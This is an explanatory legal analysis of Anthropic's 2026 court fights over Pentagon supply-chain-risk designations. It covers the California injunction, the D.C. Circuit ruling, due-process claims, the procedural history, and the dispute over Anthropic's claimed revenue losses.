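### Whether officials believed the security claims

Anthropic argued that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude. Michael called Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat" on 2 March, then emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

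According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic also objected in its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding contractors to use it. This is the weakest of the contradictions Anthropic alleged, since a customer can distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it.

The government's interest in Mythos is harder to explain. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for using Mythos in defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration". According to news reports from about that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were beginning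 to deploy it.

Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The risk may depend on the job. If Mythos reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can check that the flaw exists before changing anything, but an officer using Claude during an operation may have no time to check its answer. Lin's March injunction had left civilian agencies free to use Anthropic's products.

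That explanation fits NASA better than the NSA. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the designation under the 2018 act was still in force, though the agency may have had an exemption.

The government responded to the argument about the email by saying that if its motive had been to punish speech, it would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public. Lin thought officials were punishing the company publicly while trying to reach a quiet deal.

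Officials who wanted to silence a critic would not usually offer it a new contract, and neither would officials who feared that a supplier might sabotage military software. The email fits at least as well with another explanation, that officials used the designation as leverage to obtain the clause. If so, the D.C. Circuit was right that the contract caused the exclusion, but the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage was not the real reason.

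### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and hear objections before it takes away a protected interest. Damage to a reputation qualifies only if the government also removes some legal right or benefit, a combination that lawyers call "stigma-plus".

The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1971 to a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers, which was the stigma, and barred others from selling them alcohol, which was the "plus". Lin found both in Anthropic's case, because officials had labelled it a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

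She held that the Pentagon should have told Anthropic about the proposed designation, disclosed the unclassified evidence and allowed a written reply before acting. She drew this standard partly from a D.C. Circuit ruling of 18 August 2026 for Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that even a company with that label was entitled to respond first, unless there was a specific need for speed.

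Anthropic received notice of both designations on 4 March but did not see the factual basis for the Section 3252 designation until after it had sued. Lin thought this mattered because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, was a mistake the company could easily have corrected.

Under the 2018 act, Hegseth skipped the usual 30-day wait by claiming urgency. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

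The D.C. Circuit majority treated any error in not giving Anthropic advance notice as harmless because of that later review. The judges wrote that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", so it could not show that an earlier challenge would have helped. They also held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to act before hearing from the company.

Hegseth's refusal in June to change his decision is weak evidence of what he would have decided if he had heard from Anthropic first, because he had told the public on 27 February that the decision was final. The majority still has a fair point about the outcome, since he refused even though Michael had dropped his claim about interference during an operation by late March.

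The urgency is also questionable, since the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. A 30-day wait would have let contractors add Claude to more products, but the department could have told them not to on particular contracts. In its petition for rehearing, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic complained that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

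### The course of the two cases

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In her injunction of 26 March, Lin called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The administration then removed the labels covered by her order and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

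On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of having a court manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. They still expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted that Trump appointed Judges Katsas and Rao, while Joe Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, the third D.C. judge and also a Republican appointee, sided with Anthropic in the end. Bloomberg Government reported that she said at the 19 May hearing, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness".

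Two days after the hearing, the D.C. judges asked for further written arguments. On 24 June they combined Anthropic's second petition with its first, and another round of briefs followed. Lin held her own final hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) recorded as it happened in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

In her August ruling, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no part in the measures. But she made the protection against the measures permanent and refused the government's request to delay it for seven days.

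On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the majority, in finding no sign of retaliation, had overlooked the Pentagon's own words, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's and with earlier rulings. The company warned that American businesses could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

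The full court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that it probably would, because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict over retaliation also give the other judges reasons to rehear the case.

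The status of the government's appeals in California is less clear. The government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The D.C. Circuit has since ruled, but there is no public sign that the appeal has resumed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's final ruling. It is not publicly clear whether it did.

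### What the Pentagon may do now

The two rulings can operate together because they cover different measures.

| Measure | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying models from other companies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's systems and defence contracts | Forbidden under Section 3252 | Allowed under the 2018 act | Allowed |
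| Barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic | Forbidden | Not at issue | Forbidden |
| Carrying out Trump's ban in other agencies | Forbidden for most agencies that Anthropic sued | Not at issue | Forbidden for those agencies, which may still change suppliers for lawful reasons |

If the full D.C. Circuit ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude. The company would mainly regain the chance to supply contractors working on defence projects, and it would no longer be officially labelled a security risk.

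### Anthropic's predicted and actual losses

Anthropic had predicted that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Some losses came quickly. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

The government answered with April and June news reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and noted that the company's valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already blocking most of the measures. The growth therefore does not show that Anthropic's prediction was wrong, since the company had assumed it would lose all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors.

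Lin's injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 act, so Anthropic was growing while that designation was in force. That growth makes the D.C. Circuit's description of a "relatively contained" financial risk look reasonable for that designation alone.

A company can grow and still lose a lot of business. For example, a hypothetical firm that expected its revenue to rise from $10 billion to $30 billion, but reached only $27 billion, would have lost $3 billion in expected revenue while almost tripling in size. To measure Anthropic's loss, an analyst would need to know how much defence-related business it had before March, how much it kept, and which other customers left because of the label. Anthropic does not appear to have published this information.
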